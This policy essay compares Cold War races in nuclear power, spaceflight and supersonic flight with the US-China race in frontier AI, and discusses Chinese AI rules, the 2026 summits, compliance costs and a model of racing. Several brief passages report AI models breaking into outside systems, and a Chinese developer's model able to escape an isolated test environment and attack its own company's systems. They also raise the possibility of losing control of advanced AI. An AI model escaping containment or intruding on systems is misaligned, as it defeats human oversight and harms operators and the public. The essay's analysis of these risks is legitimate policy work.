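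The new plants were also much larger. Engineers had expected the thick building around a reactor to contain even a complete meltdown, but in 1967 an AEC task force concluded that in a large plant it might not. Safety now depended heavily on emergency cooling systems, which would pump water onto the fuel if a pipe broke.

Tests in Idaho in late 1970 and early 1971 suggested that emergency cooling systems might fail. Researchers let the water escape through a break in a small model reactor and then injected emergency coolant. Steam pressure blocked the coolant, and about 90% of it flowed out through the break without reaching the core, a result nobody had predicted. The model's core was only 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches in a real reactor, so the result did not prove that real systems would fail.

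The AEC tried to keep the tests out of public view and withheld information from the Joint Committee. In June 1971 it issued temporary standards for cooling systems, which forced some plants to run at lower power. Critics found the standards vague, and some scientists at the AEC's own laboratories had similar doubts. The agency then held 135 days of hearings over a year and a half, which filled more than 22,000 pages. The final rule made small but important changes to the temporary standards.

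Walker and Wellock attribute the secrecy to power shortages, pressure to speed up licensing and the AEC's wish to protect funding for breeder reactors. They do not mention fear of the Soviet Union. An agency committed to a technology can evidently delay safety rules without a foreign rival as justification.

The courts also forced the AEC to change. A law that took effect in January 1970 required federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of their decisions. The AEC planned to rely on other agencies' assessments and to consider environmental objections only if someone raised them at a hearing. Opponents of the Calvert Cliffs nuclear plant in Maryland sued, and in July 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the AEC's reading of the law "makes a mockery of the Act". The AEC's new chairman, James Schlesinger, decided not to appeal. That October he told industry leaders not to expect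 the agency to "fight the industry's political, social, and commercial battles".

In 1974 Congress split the AEC, giving its regulatory work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and its energy research to another agency. Critics had compared the old arrangement to a fox guarding a henhouse, but President Nixon's motive was different. After the Arab oil embargo, he wanted a separate agency that could license plants faster. The Joint Committee's staff had considered a split after the Fermi dispute and advised against it, mainly because there were too few qualified people to staff a separate regulator. Governments today face a similar shortage of people who can test frontier models.

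Rivalry with the Soviet Union thus helped create a conflict of interest that lasted twenty years, but it had little to do with the conflict's later effects or its end. The FRONTIER Act would risk a milder version of the same conflict, because it would give emergency powers over AI models to the commerce secretary, whose department also promotes American industry.

A separate agency can also lose its independence. In May 2025 Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its regulations, and in June he dismissed one of its commissioners. No president had dismissed an NRC commissioner before, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The transformation of the NRC*.

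### Spaceflight

In 1961 President Kennedy set the goal of landing Americans on the Moon before the decade ended. On 27 January 1967 a fire during a launchpad rehearsal killed the astronauts Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee. Their Apollo cabin contained pure oxygen under pressure and a lot of flammable material, and its hatch opened inward. NASA had not classed the test as hazardous, because the rocket held no fuel.

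NASA then flew no astronauts for 20 months, although it had less than three years left to meet Kennedy's deadline and could not be sure how close the Soviet Union was to a Moon landing. Engineers redesigned the hatch, replaced flammable materials and stopped filling the cabin with pure oxygen on the launchpad. Congress required the agency to have an outside safety panel.

The United States still reached the Moon first, in July 1969, despite the delay. NASA went on testing its rockets without crews. In April 1967 the Soviet cosmonaut Vladimir Komarov died when the parachute system on Soyuz 1 failed, and Soviet crewed flights stopped for 18 months. NASA could not have counted on that accident, but a rival that takes more risks to win is also more likely to have an accident that delays it.

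Apollo is good evidence that a country can pause during a race without losing it. It is weaker evidence about regulation, because NASA ran the program and decided when to fly, and no company was demanding to launch against the government's wishes.

Private spaceflight is a closer parallel. On the day of the fire, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union opened the Outer Space Treaty for signature. The Soviet Union had wanted to reserve space for governments, while the United States wanted to leave room for companies. As a compromise, Article VI allows private activity but requires each government to authorize and continually supervise what its companies do. Governments are also liable for damage that objects launched from their territory cause in other countries. Rivalry helped produce these rules, because neither side wanted the other to be able to disown what its citizens launched.

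The treaty created the duty long before there was a private launch industry that could object to it. When a Texas company launched a small rocket in 1982, it had to get approvals from several federal agencies. Congress simplified this with the Commercial Space Launch Act of 1984, which requires a license from the Department of Transportation for private launches. The department must consider public safety, national security and foreign policy.

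Companies gained from the 1984 law too, since one license was easier to get than a series of separate approvals. By then their main foreign competitor was Europe's Arianespace rather than the Soviet Union. The Act required the department to promote the industry as well as regulate it, a mistake Congress had already made with nuclear power. In 1988 Congress also copied the Price-Anderson model by requiring launch companies to buy insurance and offering government help with larger claims.

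### Supersonic aircraft

In June 1963 Kennedy announced that the United States would develop a supersonic transport, or SST, an airliner that flies faster than sound. Britain and France were already building Concorde, the Soviet Union was working on the Tu-144, and Pan Am had ordered Concordes the day before. Gizmodo quotes Kennedy as wanting an airliner "superior to that being built in any other country of the world". The government agreed to pay most of the development costs.

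Bell (1974), in *Congress and the supersonic transport, 1960-1971*, argues that foreign competition was the immediate reason for the American program. Competition also made the aircraft harder to build. President Johnson wanted a plane clearly better than Concorde, so he chose a design that would fly at nearly three times the speed of sound rather than about twice. Boeing won the contract with wings that could swing back in flight, then abandoned them in 1968 because of technical problems.

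By 1970 opponents were objecting that the aircraft would make a sonic boom, a shock wave that people on the ground hear as an explosion. Scientists also disagreed about whether its exhaust would damage the ozone layer and cause more skin cancer, and economists doubted that the government would get its money back. In December 1969 the Senate had voted 58 to 22 against cutting all funding, but support then collapsed.

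| Date | Chamber | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 December 1970 | Senate | Remove all $290 million for the SST | Passed, 52–41 |
| 8 December 1970 | House | Tell negotiators to accept the Senate's cut | Failed, 174–213 |
| 18 March 1971 | House | Remove all funding | Passed, 217–203 |
| 24 March 1971 | Senate | Restore the funding | Failed, 46–51 |
| 19 May 1971 | Senate | Revive the program, as the House had voted to do a week earlier | Failed, 37–58 |

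The figures come from Bell and Voteview's *Key Vote 92nd Congress > Senate > Vote 23*, except those for the last vote, which come from The Press' *S.S.T. VOTE* (1971). By then, Congress had spent nearly $1 billion on an aircraft that never flew.

Supporters emphasized the foreign threat as much as they could. Labor unions and companies bought newspaper advertisements with a picture of the Tu-144 and the words "the best that rubles could buy". The program's director, William Magruder, warned that America's share of the jet market outside the communist countries would fall by 15% if the Europeans succeeded. Opponents answered that it would still have 69%, in effect accepting that the country might lose some of the market but denying that this would be a disaster.

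Nixon lobbied hard for the SST. Time's *How the SST Died* reports that he wrote to Senator Margaret Chase Smith of Maine, whose vote was in doubt, to say he was saving a naval shipyard that served her state. She showed the letter to reporters. Clinton Anderson, the senator behind the nuclear insurance law, had supported the SST but voted against it in March. He said his mail had been heavily against the plane.

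Bell later sent questionnaires to nearly 400 current and former members of Congress. Many of the supporters who replied thought someone would build an SST, so America might as well do it. Senator James McClure of Idaho added that other countries "do not share the concern for environmental problems" and would build dirtier ones. People now make much the same argument about Chinese AI. Former Senator Eugene McCarthy of Minnesota, who opposed the program, said the country did not have to build something just to prove that it could.

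Among lawmakers who switched to opposing the SST, more cited cost or other priorities than the environment. Bell concludes that neither economic nor environmental objections alone could have stopped it. Many lawmakers never replied to the survey, and those who did were recalling votes from three or four years earlier, so it is not possible to determine from the responses exactly how much each reason mattered. They do show that lawmakers who took foreign competition seriously could still decide that competing over a particular technology was not worthwhile.

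Opponents of funding an American supersonic airliner were probably right about the money. Concorde and the Tu-144 needed huge subsidies, and their makers built only 20 Concordes and 17 Tu-144s, according to Invention & Technology's *The Other Ssts*. Both types had fatal crashes. If Congress had accepted the race argument, it would have spent much more on an aircraft that airlines did not want.

Ending a subsidy is different from imposing a safety rule. Congress stopped paying for Boeing's supersonic airliner but did not forbid the company to build it, and Boeing could not afford to continue alone. Frontier AI developers raise most of their money from private investors, so Congress could not stop them by cutting funding.

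On 27 April 1973, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over American land or territorial waters (New Atlas, 2023). The ban had its origins in a 1968 accident. According to NASA, a military jet's sonic boom broke 200 windows at the Air Force Academy's chapel and injured a dozen people. Weeks later, Congress told the FAA to develop standards for aircraft noise and sonic booms.

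By 1973 the ban did little harm to American manufacturers, because they had no supersonic airliner to sell. It hurt Concorde, which could not fly at full speed between American cities. *It's Time to Let Supersonic Flight Soar Again*, an opinion article in the conservative Daily Signal, suggests that the government wanted to save face after losing the race. That motive may have made the ban easier to adopt, but it can't explain the origin of the idea, since the FAA proposed the rule before Congress canceled the American plane.

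The race has recently helped to undo the ban. In June 2025 Trump signed an order called "Leading the World in Supersonic Flight", which directed the FAA to repeal it. DLA Piper's *Proposed FAA rule would allow civil supersonic flight over the United States* (2026) reports that the agency proposed on 2 July 2026 to replace the ban with a noise limit. *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight as Congress Considers* (2026), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the American strategy as part of a "global race". But the FAA (2026) also cites technical advances that could make flights quieter on the ground. If people on the ground hear no damaging boom, a noise limit protects them as well as a speed limit does.

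### How far the comparison with AI holds

These cases show that a government can bind its own industry during a serious technological race. But we can't use them to estimate how likely Congress is to regulate frontier AI, because they are a few famous examples from one country, and their differences from AI matter as much as their similarities.

The most important difference from AI is what people thought they would lose by falling behind. Nuclear electricity, Moon landings and fast airliners brought prestige, exports and some technical knowledge, but hardly anyone expected the country that built the best airliner to dominate the world. Believers in the dominance doctrine expect AI to bring decisive military power, so they would say that nuclear weapons are the better comparison. The United States was much less willing to limit those weapons alone. It stopped testing them in the atmosphere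 for good only under a 1963 treaty with Britain and the Soviet Union, after an earlier pause ended when the Soviet Union resumed testing. The Cold War therefore supports moderate safety rules better than it supports a unilateral halt in AI research.

#### State control

The federal government had more power over these technologies than it has over AI. It owned the nuclear fuel that power companies used, ran the Moon program, paid for most of the supersonic transport program and employed many of the leading experts. Frontier AI developers own their models, employ most of the specialists and can train a model without government permission. Congress would have to create powers over AI that the Atomic Energy Commission and NASA already had in their fields.

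State control did not guarantee caution, however. The AEC could have delayed the Fermi reactor but chose not to. Private ownership at least makes it possible to have a regulator with no stake in the product, as long as the government does not also make the regulator responsible for winning the race.

#### Secrecy

Cold War secrecy protected the AEC from criticism as well as from Soviet spies. Safety rules became stricter after outsiders learned what the agency's advisers and researchers already knew, first about the Fermi reactor and then about emergency cooling. Private companies hold most of the relevant knowledge about AI, and the government can hide the rest by classifying its tests, as it does under Trump's order of June 2026. Laws that make developers publish safety frameworks and report incidents therefore address the same lack of public information that nuclear regulation had from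 the start.

#### Visible accidents

Like the Apollo fire and the broken windows in Colorado, the March 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania made it hard to deny that something was wrong. About half of a reactor's core melted. The NRC did not license another plant to run at full power until August 1980. It also required stricter operator training, put at least two inspectors at every site and required evacuation plans for people within ten miles.

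AI accidents may be harder to see. The models that broke into outside systems in 2026 left no wreckage, and the public learned about some of the break-ins only because companies disclosed them. The main American response so far has been a voluntary accord. Waiting for a disaster to produce political support would be a terrible plan if the worst danger is an irreversible loss of control.

A rival's accident can also hurt everyone in the industry. After the Soviet reactor at Chernobyl exploded in 1986, 78% of Americans in one poll opposed building more nuclear plants, although American reactors had a very different design. A reckless Chinese AI developer might likewise cause an accident that sets back American companies, rather than overtake them.

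#### Pace

Nuclear regulators had years to learn while a company built a plant. AI companies would release several generations of models during an 18-month review, so an AI regulator would need quick tests and standing access to developers.

The two-stage license also relied on the fact that a reactor without fuel cannot melt down, which made it reasonable to let a company start building before it had answered every safety question. An AI model, however, can become dangerous during training or testing, long before its developer applies to release it. If a frontier AI law copied the nuclear system and put its main check just before release, that check could come too late.

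## China's own binding AI rules and its talks with the United States

The fourth premise of the race argument is that China would not slow down if the United States did. Chinese developers do face serious rules, though people who make the argument often imply otherwise. Some of these rules are stricter than anything in force in the United States, but China's rules mostly control what AI tells the public and do much less to prevent the disasters that American frontier bills target.

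### What Chinese developers must do before release

Beijing began regulating AI seriously in 2021, according to Sheehan, and has since issued more than half a dozen binding national rules. Most cover a single technology or problem.

| Rule | In force from | What companies must do |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | March 2022 | File details of influential algorithms with the government and let users turn off personalized recommendations |
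| Synthetic media, including deepfakes | January 2023 | Label realistic fakes and verify users' identities |
| Generative AI | August 2023 | Test and register services before offering them to the public |
| Labels on AI-generated content | September 2025 | Add visible labels, and hidden ones in the file's data |
| AI companions | 2026 | Protect children and watch for users who become dependent |

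The generative AI rule has affected developers most. Before a company can offer a chatbot to the Chinese public, it must register the service with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. According to Lawfare, the application includes a security self-assessment of more than 100 pages, which covers where the training data came from. The company must also test the model with thousands of questions on sensitive subjects, from age discrimination to "incitement to subvert state power". Sheehan reports that the model has to answer at least 90% of them "correctly", and that developers must screen their training data in a similar way. By the end of 2025, companies had registered 748 services.

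Officials' first draft was harsher, requiring all training data to obey the censorship rules and reflect "core socialist values". According to The New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules*, this would have set Chinese developers back by months, because their models learned partly from foreign websites that contain censored material. The requirement never took effect. Chinese regulators evidently worry about slowing their companies too.

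China softened its draft rule on AI companions but strengthened the rule's protections for children, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. The final version bans virtual partners for minors and requires parental consent for children under 14. Providers must send users a reminder after two hours of continuous chatting. They must also assess a service's security at launch, after major technical changes, and when it reaches a million registered users (University of Cologne's *Regulation of AI*). Enforcement of China's AI rules intensified in 2026, largely because of the labeling requirements, according to China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026).

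### How far the rules cover catastrophic risk

The generative AI rule applies to services for the public, so a developer can train a model and use it internally without registering it.

The Chinese government has addressed catastrophic risk mainly in guidance that creates no legal duties. The second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2025, contains more than 30 measures, such as the ability to return to an earlier version of a model (Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*). It acknowledges that people could misuse open models, but the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found its response unsatisfying because the framework only calls for closer assessment of how flaws spread from those models. The third version, issued on 14 September 2026, also outlines principles, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering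 AI agent risks necessary* (2026).

Official concern about AI risks has grown in China. In late 2025 a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that people might lose control of highly advanced AI, but ranked this a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon (Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China*, #24). By September 2026 China's AI regulator was warning about loss of control and biological risks, according to *AI Safety in China*. The authorities have also started building a safety benchmark for large models, though *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) mentions data leaks and false answers as the problems the benchmark addresses.

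China still had no national law dedicated to AI on 4 November 2026, when Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported that the government would speed up work on one. Officials promised safety standards covering development as well as use, but released no text or timetable (AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026)).

Existing law could still stop some dangerous releases. Compliance Week's *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* (2026) makes this point in its title. Regulators who already decide which chatbots can launch could refuse one that is too good at hacking, if they had suitable tests. *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* (Yablonskaya, 2026) summarizes a Supreme People's Court opinion under which courts can also award damages for harm that generative AI causes, but only if the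 provider was at fault.

For now, much depends on what Chinese companies choose to do. In December 2026 the Chinese developer MiniMax said that its new model, M4, could break some published encryption schemes, escape from an isolated test environment and attack the company's own systems. MiniMax withheld some of these abilities from the public version and offered them only to selected Chinese research institutions. DeepSeek published a policy on systemic risks around the same time. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, presents both measures as voluntary.

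Chinese developers therefore appear to have no legal duty like the one in California's SB 53 to publish and follow a plan for catastrophic risks. An American company that says its Chinese competitors don't face this kind of safety rule is right, but it would be wrong to say that they face no regulation.

Chinese officials began discussing limits on foreign access to the country's best AI models in June 2026, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*. China had new AI export controls by late October, though Concordia AI said they would not end the release of open models. The Chinese government, like the US government, seems more willing to restrict foreign access to AI than to limit what its own developers build.

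### Catching up under regulation

Sheehan disputes the race argument on the grounds that China largely caught up with the United States during four years in which it had the world's most burdensome AI rules. When the generative AI rule took effect in 2023, the best Chinese models were far behind and seemed likely to fall further back. Some companies then waited months for permission to launch, and others abandoned generative AI for industrial uses. Yet by early 2025 DeepSeek was competing with the leading American developers.

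Sheehan gives most of the credit for this to China's researchers and large technology companies, and doesn't claim that regulation caused it. He also says that American companies have since regained some of their advantage because they have more money and computing power. But he thinks the way China regulated helped limit the damage. Officials wrote narrow rules quickly, left many details to technical standards that companies helped write, and revised their approach as they learned. They had only a crude understanding of algorithms in 2022, but after years of meeting with developers and reviewing their test results, they could enforce the rules faster and more sensibly.

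China's rules did not cripple its developers, but that is only weak evidence about how rules would affect the leading country. China's tests delayed model releases more than the research behind them, and a developer that is behind can learn from its rivals' models. We also can't observe how far Chinese developers would have got without the rules, or what the companies that gave up might have built.

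China's record also does not refute the fourth premise. The American lead already reflects any effect of China's existing rules, so those rules would not offset the delay from a new American rule. The premise is false only if Beijing would respond to American restraint with more restraint of its own, or if Chinese developers would slow down for other reasons, such as having fewer new American models to copy.

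### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

Beijing's response would depend partly on what it wants from AI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes this conclusion and largely agrees with it.

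In an essay for The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, wrote that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental tasks, was close. They wrote that China's leaders had not made AGI a national goal and that their AI+ Initiative aimed to get businesses to use AI. According to a Transformer article based on a paper its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, the initiative never mentions AGI or superintelligence. The government also hasn't tried to bring the country's computing power under central control, which a serious state project would need. By contrast, in 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an American body, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI.

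There is some evidence on the other side:

- China's five-year plan of March 2026 says the country will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence".
- Alibaba's chief executive has called AGI the company's main objective, as Amadori and colleagues note, and the heads of DeepSeek and Zhipu have similar ambitions.
- The state-owned Bank of China has promised the AI industry 1 trillion yuan of financing, about $140 billion, over five years.

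The Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* (2026) goes further, saying Chinese developers closed the gap at the Communist Party's behest and with its substantial help.

None of this shows that the Chinese state is racing to build superintelligence. The plan's wording is cautious, and the bank's money is for a whole industry. Transformer notes that Zhipu had raised only about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. But China may be holding back out of necessity. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy, told Transformer that Chinese companies lack the chips and capital to bet everything on ever larger models. If so, more chips, whether licensed or smuggled, could change their strategy. A secret government project would also leave little trace in public plans.

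Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument is strongest against the dominance doctrine, which makes every month of the lead seem decisive. It is weaker against someone who only wants American companies to sell the best AI, because Alibaba and DeepSeek could overtake them without a national plan for superintelligence.

His argument also suggests that American talk of a race could make the fourth premise come true. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if it believes the United States is racing. In July 2025 the White House published an AI plan that opened by describing a race for "global dominance". Samm Sacks, who attended a meeting in Shanghai, reported that a Chinese participant there said this made things very hard for people in China who wanted safety guardrails. Beijing's position may still be open. An expert interviewed in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* said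 Chinese leaders had put AI safety on their agenda but had not made up their minds about it.

### The summits of 2026

China and the United States held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House put this in its written account of their meeting. The talks then lapsed until President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026.

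After that visit, China's foreign ministry said the presidents had agreed to launch a government-to-government dialogue on AI (Geopolitechs, *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the planned talks on "AI protocols" one of the visit's three most important achievements (Wagner and Lindblad, 2026, *China-US launch AI dialogue*).

After Xi visited Washington in September, the United States announced a bilateral AI dialogue, much as China had in May, and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). If an American model escaped during a test and broke into a Chinese power company, the United States could use the channel to explain that it was an accident before China took it for an attack. But neither the dialogue nor the channel limits what developers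 can build. Jeffrey Prescott of the Carnegie Endowment accused both governments and the AI industry of choosing "ceremony over action".

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, according to *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026). In its account of the meeting, China said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Bessent described a more specific agreement, that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Such an agreement would go well beyond the 2024 nuclear commitment, but Voice of America reports that it appeared in no written statement released after the talks.

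By early December 2026, the two governments had announced ways to talk about AI and endorsed a general principle, but they had not published any limit on training, testing or releasing a model. Someone who believes that China would match American restraint can cite friendlier official statements, but not a commitment.

### Whether a deal has to come first

Nur Laiq, a fellow at New York University's Center on International Cooperation, wants the two countries to reach an agreement before they regulate. Laiq's *Want AI Regulation?* likens the present race to a nuclear buildup in which private laboratories compete to make bombs without any rules. Starting with a deal would remove the fourth premise, because if China accepted equivalent limits and kept to them, the United States would lose little or none of its lead by regulating. Paul Triolo argues in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of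 Control* that no set of guardrails can win acceptance worldwide without the Chinese government and Chinese companies. That is a good reason to negotiate, but it doesn't mean that domestic rules have to wait.

An agreement between governments would not by itself give OpenAI or DeepSeek any legal duties. Congress would probably still have to pass a law to carry it out, and many of the objections to the FRONTIER Act would come up again. Reaching an agreement could also take a long time. McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, expects Beijing to negotiate on safety in good faith only under heavy pressure from export controls. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want the talks to aim for a modest exchange of technical best practices rather than an arms-control-style deal.

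Others reply that domestic rules make a deal easier to reach. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that American leaders are unlikely to take Chinese speeches about safety seriously while China's frontier developers have worse safety practices than xAI, and that a binding Chinese law at least as strong as SB 53 would be more convincing. The same reasoning applies to Washington, which is asking China for guardrails while federal law requires almost nothing of American frontier developers.

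Domestic rules also create the expertise a deal would need. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that without agencies able to evaluate models and set thresholds, an endorsement from the two presidents produces "a channel rather than a process". Verification is another obstacle, since each country would want proof that the other was complying. Domestic audits and incident reports would provide only part of that proof, but an inspector could do little without such records.

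The case for waiting is stronger when a rule is burdensome. If the United States stopped training larger models on its own, China could catch up and would have less reason to offer anything in return. Congress could therefore make the most burdensome duties conditional on China adopting similar ones. The duties to publish safety plans and report accidents could start at once, because American developers already have them in California.

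## How much speed safety rules would cost the leading country

The United States does not need China to match a rule that barely delays American developers. The duties already in force in California probably delay them by only days. But a six-month halt in training could put China ahead if the American lead is as short as some measurements suggest.

### How large the lead is

The size of the lead depends heavily on what people measure, and in computing power it is large. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Scott Alexander, 2025) puts America's computing power at about ten times China's and treats this as a head start of one to two years. Sheehan estimated the same ratio in 2026.

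The gap between the best models looks smaller. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites figures from Stanford's AI Index. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on pairs of anonymous answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the gap shrank from 17.5 points to 0.3 in a year. However, nobody can convert these scores directly into months of lead, and an exam can't distinguish two models once both get nearly everything right.

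Another method is to time how long a Chinese developer takes to match an American breakthrough. OpenAI released o1, its first model that reasons at length before answering, in September 2024. DeepSeek released R1, which used the same approach, four months later (Arbel and Tokson, *The AI Race Isn't Real*, 2026). But one breakthrough is a small sample, and a developer can match a rival's method while trailing in other ways.

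These model comparisons are nearly two years old, and Sheehan thinks American companies have since regained some of their advantage. A nine-month lead falls between the four months that separated o1 from R1 and Alexander's one to two years. It is a reasonable figure to use in examples, but it is not a measurement.

### What compliance costs

Alexander started his estimate of the cost of safety rules with the budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test models for dangerous abilities. He put those budgets at $5 million and $15 million a year, and allowed $25 million for a large company to do similar work. He thought training GPT-6 would probably cost $25–75 billion, so the tests would add at most 0.1%. People at AI companies told him that most of the cost would come from complexity, staff and delay, and suggested a total of 1% of training costs. He added another 1% for what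 safety advocates might ask for next, such as outside audits and checks on the location of chips.

If safety rules raise training costs by 2%, a developer that could have trained a model ten times as large as China's best can train one about 9.8 times as large. If a tenfold advantage amounts to a lead of one to two years, and every doubling of compute adds the same amount of time, the rules would shorten the United States' lead by three to six days.

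Alexander also considered what would happen if his estimate were ten times too low and governments passed ten such rules. Training costs would double, and the same arithmetic gives a loss of roughly four to seven months. Selling chips to China could set the United States back further. He cites Institute for Progress projections in which large sales of advanced chips cut the American compute advantage from at least tenfold to about twofold, which would be equivalent to losing eight months or more.

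This informal estimate relies on guessed budgets and unnamed insiders. Its main weakness is that it converts every burden of compliance into money. A company with billions of dollars still has to wait out a legally required delay, and compliance may take up the time of a few senior engineers whom it can't easily replace.

Abiri collects more careful evidence from other industries, and the results vary a lot with the design of the rules. The Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened financial regulation after the 2008 crisis, raised American banks' costs by over $50 billion a year, with small banks hit hardest. In 1992, Congress began charging drug companies fees to pay for faster reviews, and the median review of a new drug eventually fell from 26.6 months to 9.9. That is still longer than a nine-month lead, so an approval system that slow would seriously handicap AI developers if they had to stop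 work while they waited.

### Delaying a release and delaying development

During a review, developers can normally still use the new model inside the company and start training its successor. The table compares four rules, assuming that Chinese developers lose no time.

| Rule | Development time lost | Delay in releases | Nine-month lead in released models becomes | Four-month lead becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
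| All work 1% slower for two years | 0.24 months (about a week) | 0.24 months | 8.8 months | 3.8 months |
| 30-day review before release | Little or none | 1 month | 8 months | 3 months |
| 90-day review before release | Little or none | 3 months | 6 months | 1 month |
| Six-month pause in training | Up to 6 months | Up to 6 months | 3 months | China leads by 2 months |

The delay from a review does not accumulate. If every model comes out 30 days late, the tenth is still only 30 days late. The delay is shorter if the company would have spent those weeks testing the model anyway. A review can still slow development if the company needs revenue from one model to pay for the next, or has to retrain a model that fails.

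A review may set the United States back less than the table suggests, because Chinese developers who distill American models would also have to wait for those models.

How much a delayed release matters depends on why someone cares about the lead. Someone who wants American companies to sell the best AI has good reason to dislike a 90-day wait. Believers in the dominance doctrine, who are the most afraid of losing the race, expect the decisive gains to come from AI doing AI research, which a developer can continue during the review. They therefore have the least reason to object to the 30-day review in Trump's June order, or even to the 90-day review in the draft he refused to sign.

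A pause in training slows the research itself. The delay would probably be less than six months, because researchers could still run small experiments and companies could keep buying chips for a larger training run afterwards. Even so, I would not expect a country with a four-month lead to keep it.

### When AI speeds up its own development

The best counterargument to these small numbers is that each month is becoming more valuable. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. A small team spent 11 weeks examining the company's data on models, compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees.

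METR's main measure of Anthropic's models, a score that combines many benchmarks, was rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other ways of analyzing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more acceleration over the next year.

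If the pace of AI progress doubles, a one-month delay still erases one-ninth of a nine-month lead, because the delay loses twice as much progress but the lead also contains twice as much. The share grows only if the pace keeps rising. If the pace doubled every year and China followed the same path nine months behind, a one-month delay would erase about 14% of the gap in capability instead of 11%.

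Some people expect the pace to rise much faster than that. Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. If the first country to get there could stop all others, a delay that lost the leader first place would matter enormously. A one-week delay is unlikely to erase a nine-month lead, but a six-month delay might.

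Faster progress also makes safety checks more valuable. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points out that if development doubles in speed, researchers have half as long to learn from each generation of models before the next replaces it. Companies may miss warning signs. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

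### A model of a race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple mathematical model to show how competition can make developers careless. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

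A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the two teams. When e is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose an American team has a capability of 0.8, a Chinese team has 0.5, both know this, and enmity is 1. The Chinese team has nothing to lose by dropping every precaution, which would give it a score of 0.5. To stay ahead, the American team must keep its safety level to 0.3 or below, so it wins with at least a 70% chance of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.5, the American team can raise its safety level to 0.6, because the Chinese team would now rather let a fairly careful rival win than race without precautions.

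The calculation is different when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But with n teams, it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance at s = μ/(n × e). If that value exceeds 1, teams choose full safety.

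With μ set to 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows only its own | All teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Knowledge of capabilities makes the race more dangerous because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to cut corners. This could be an argument against publishing how fast a developer is advancing. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". But laws like California's SB 53 mostly make developers disclose their precautions, not their capabilities.

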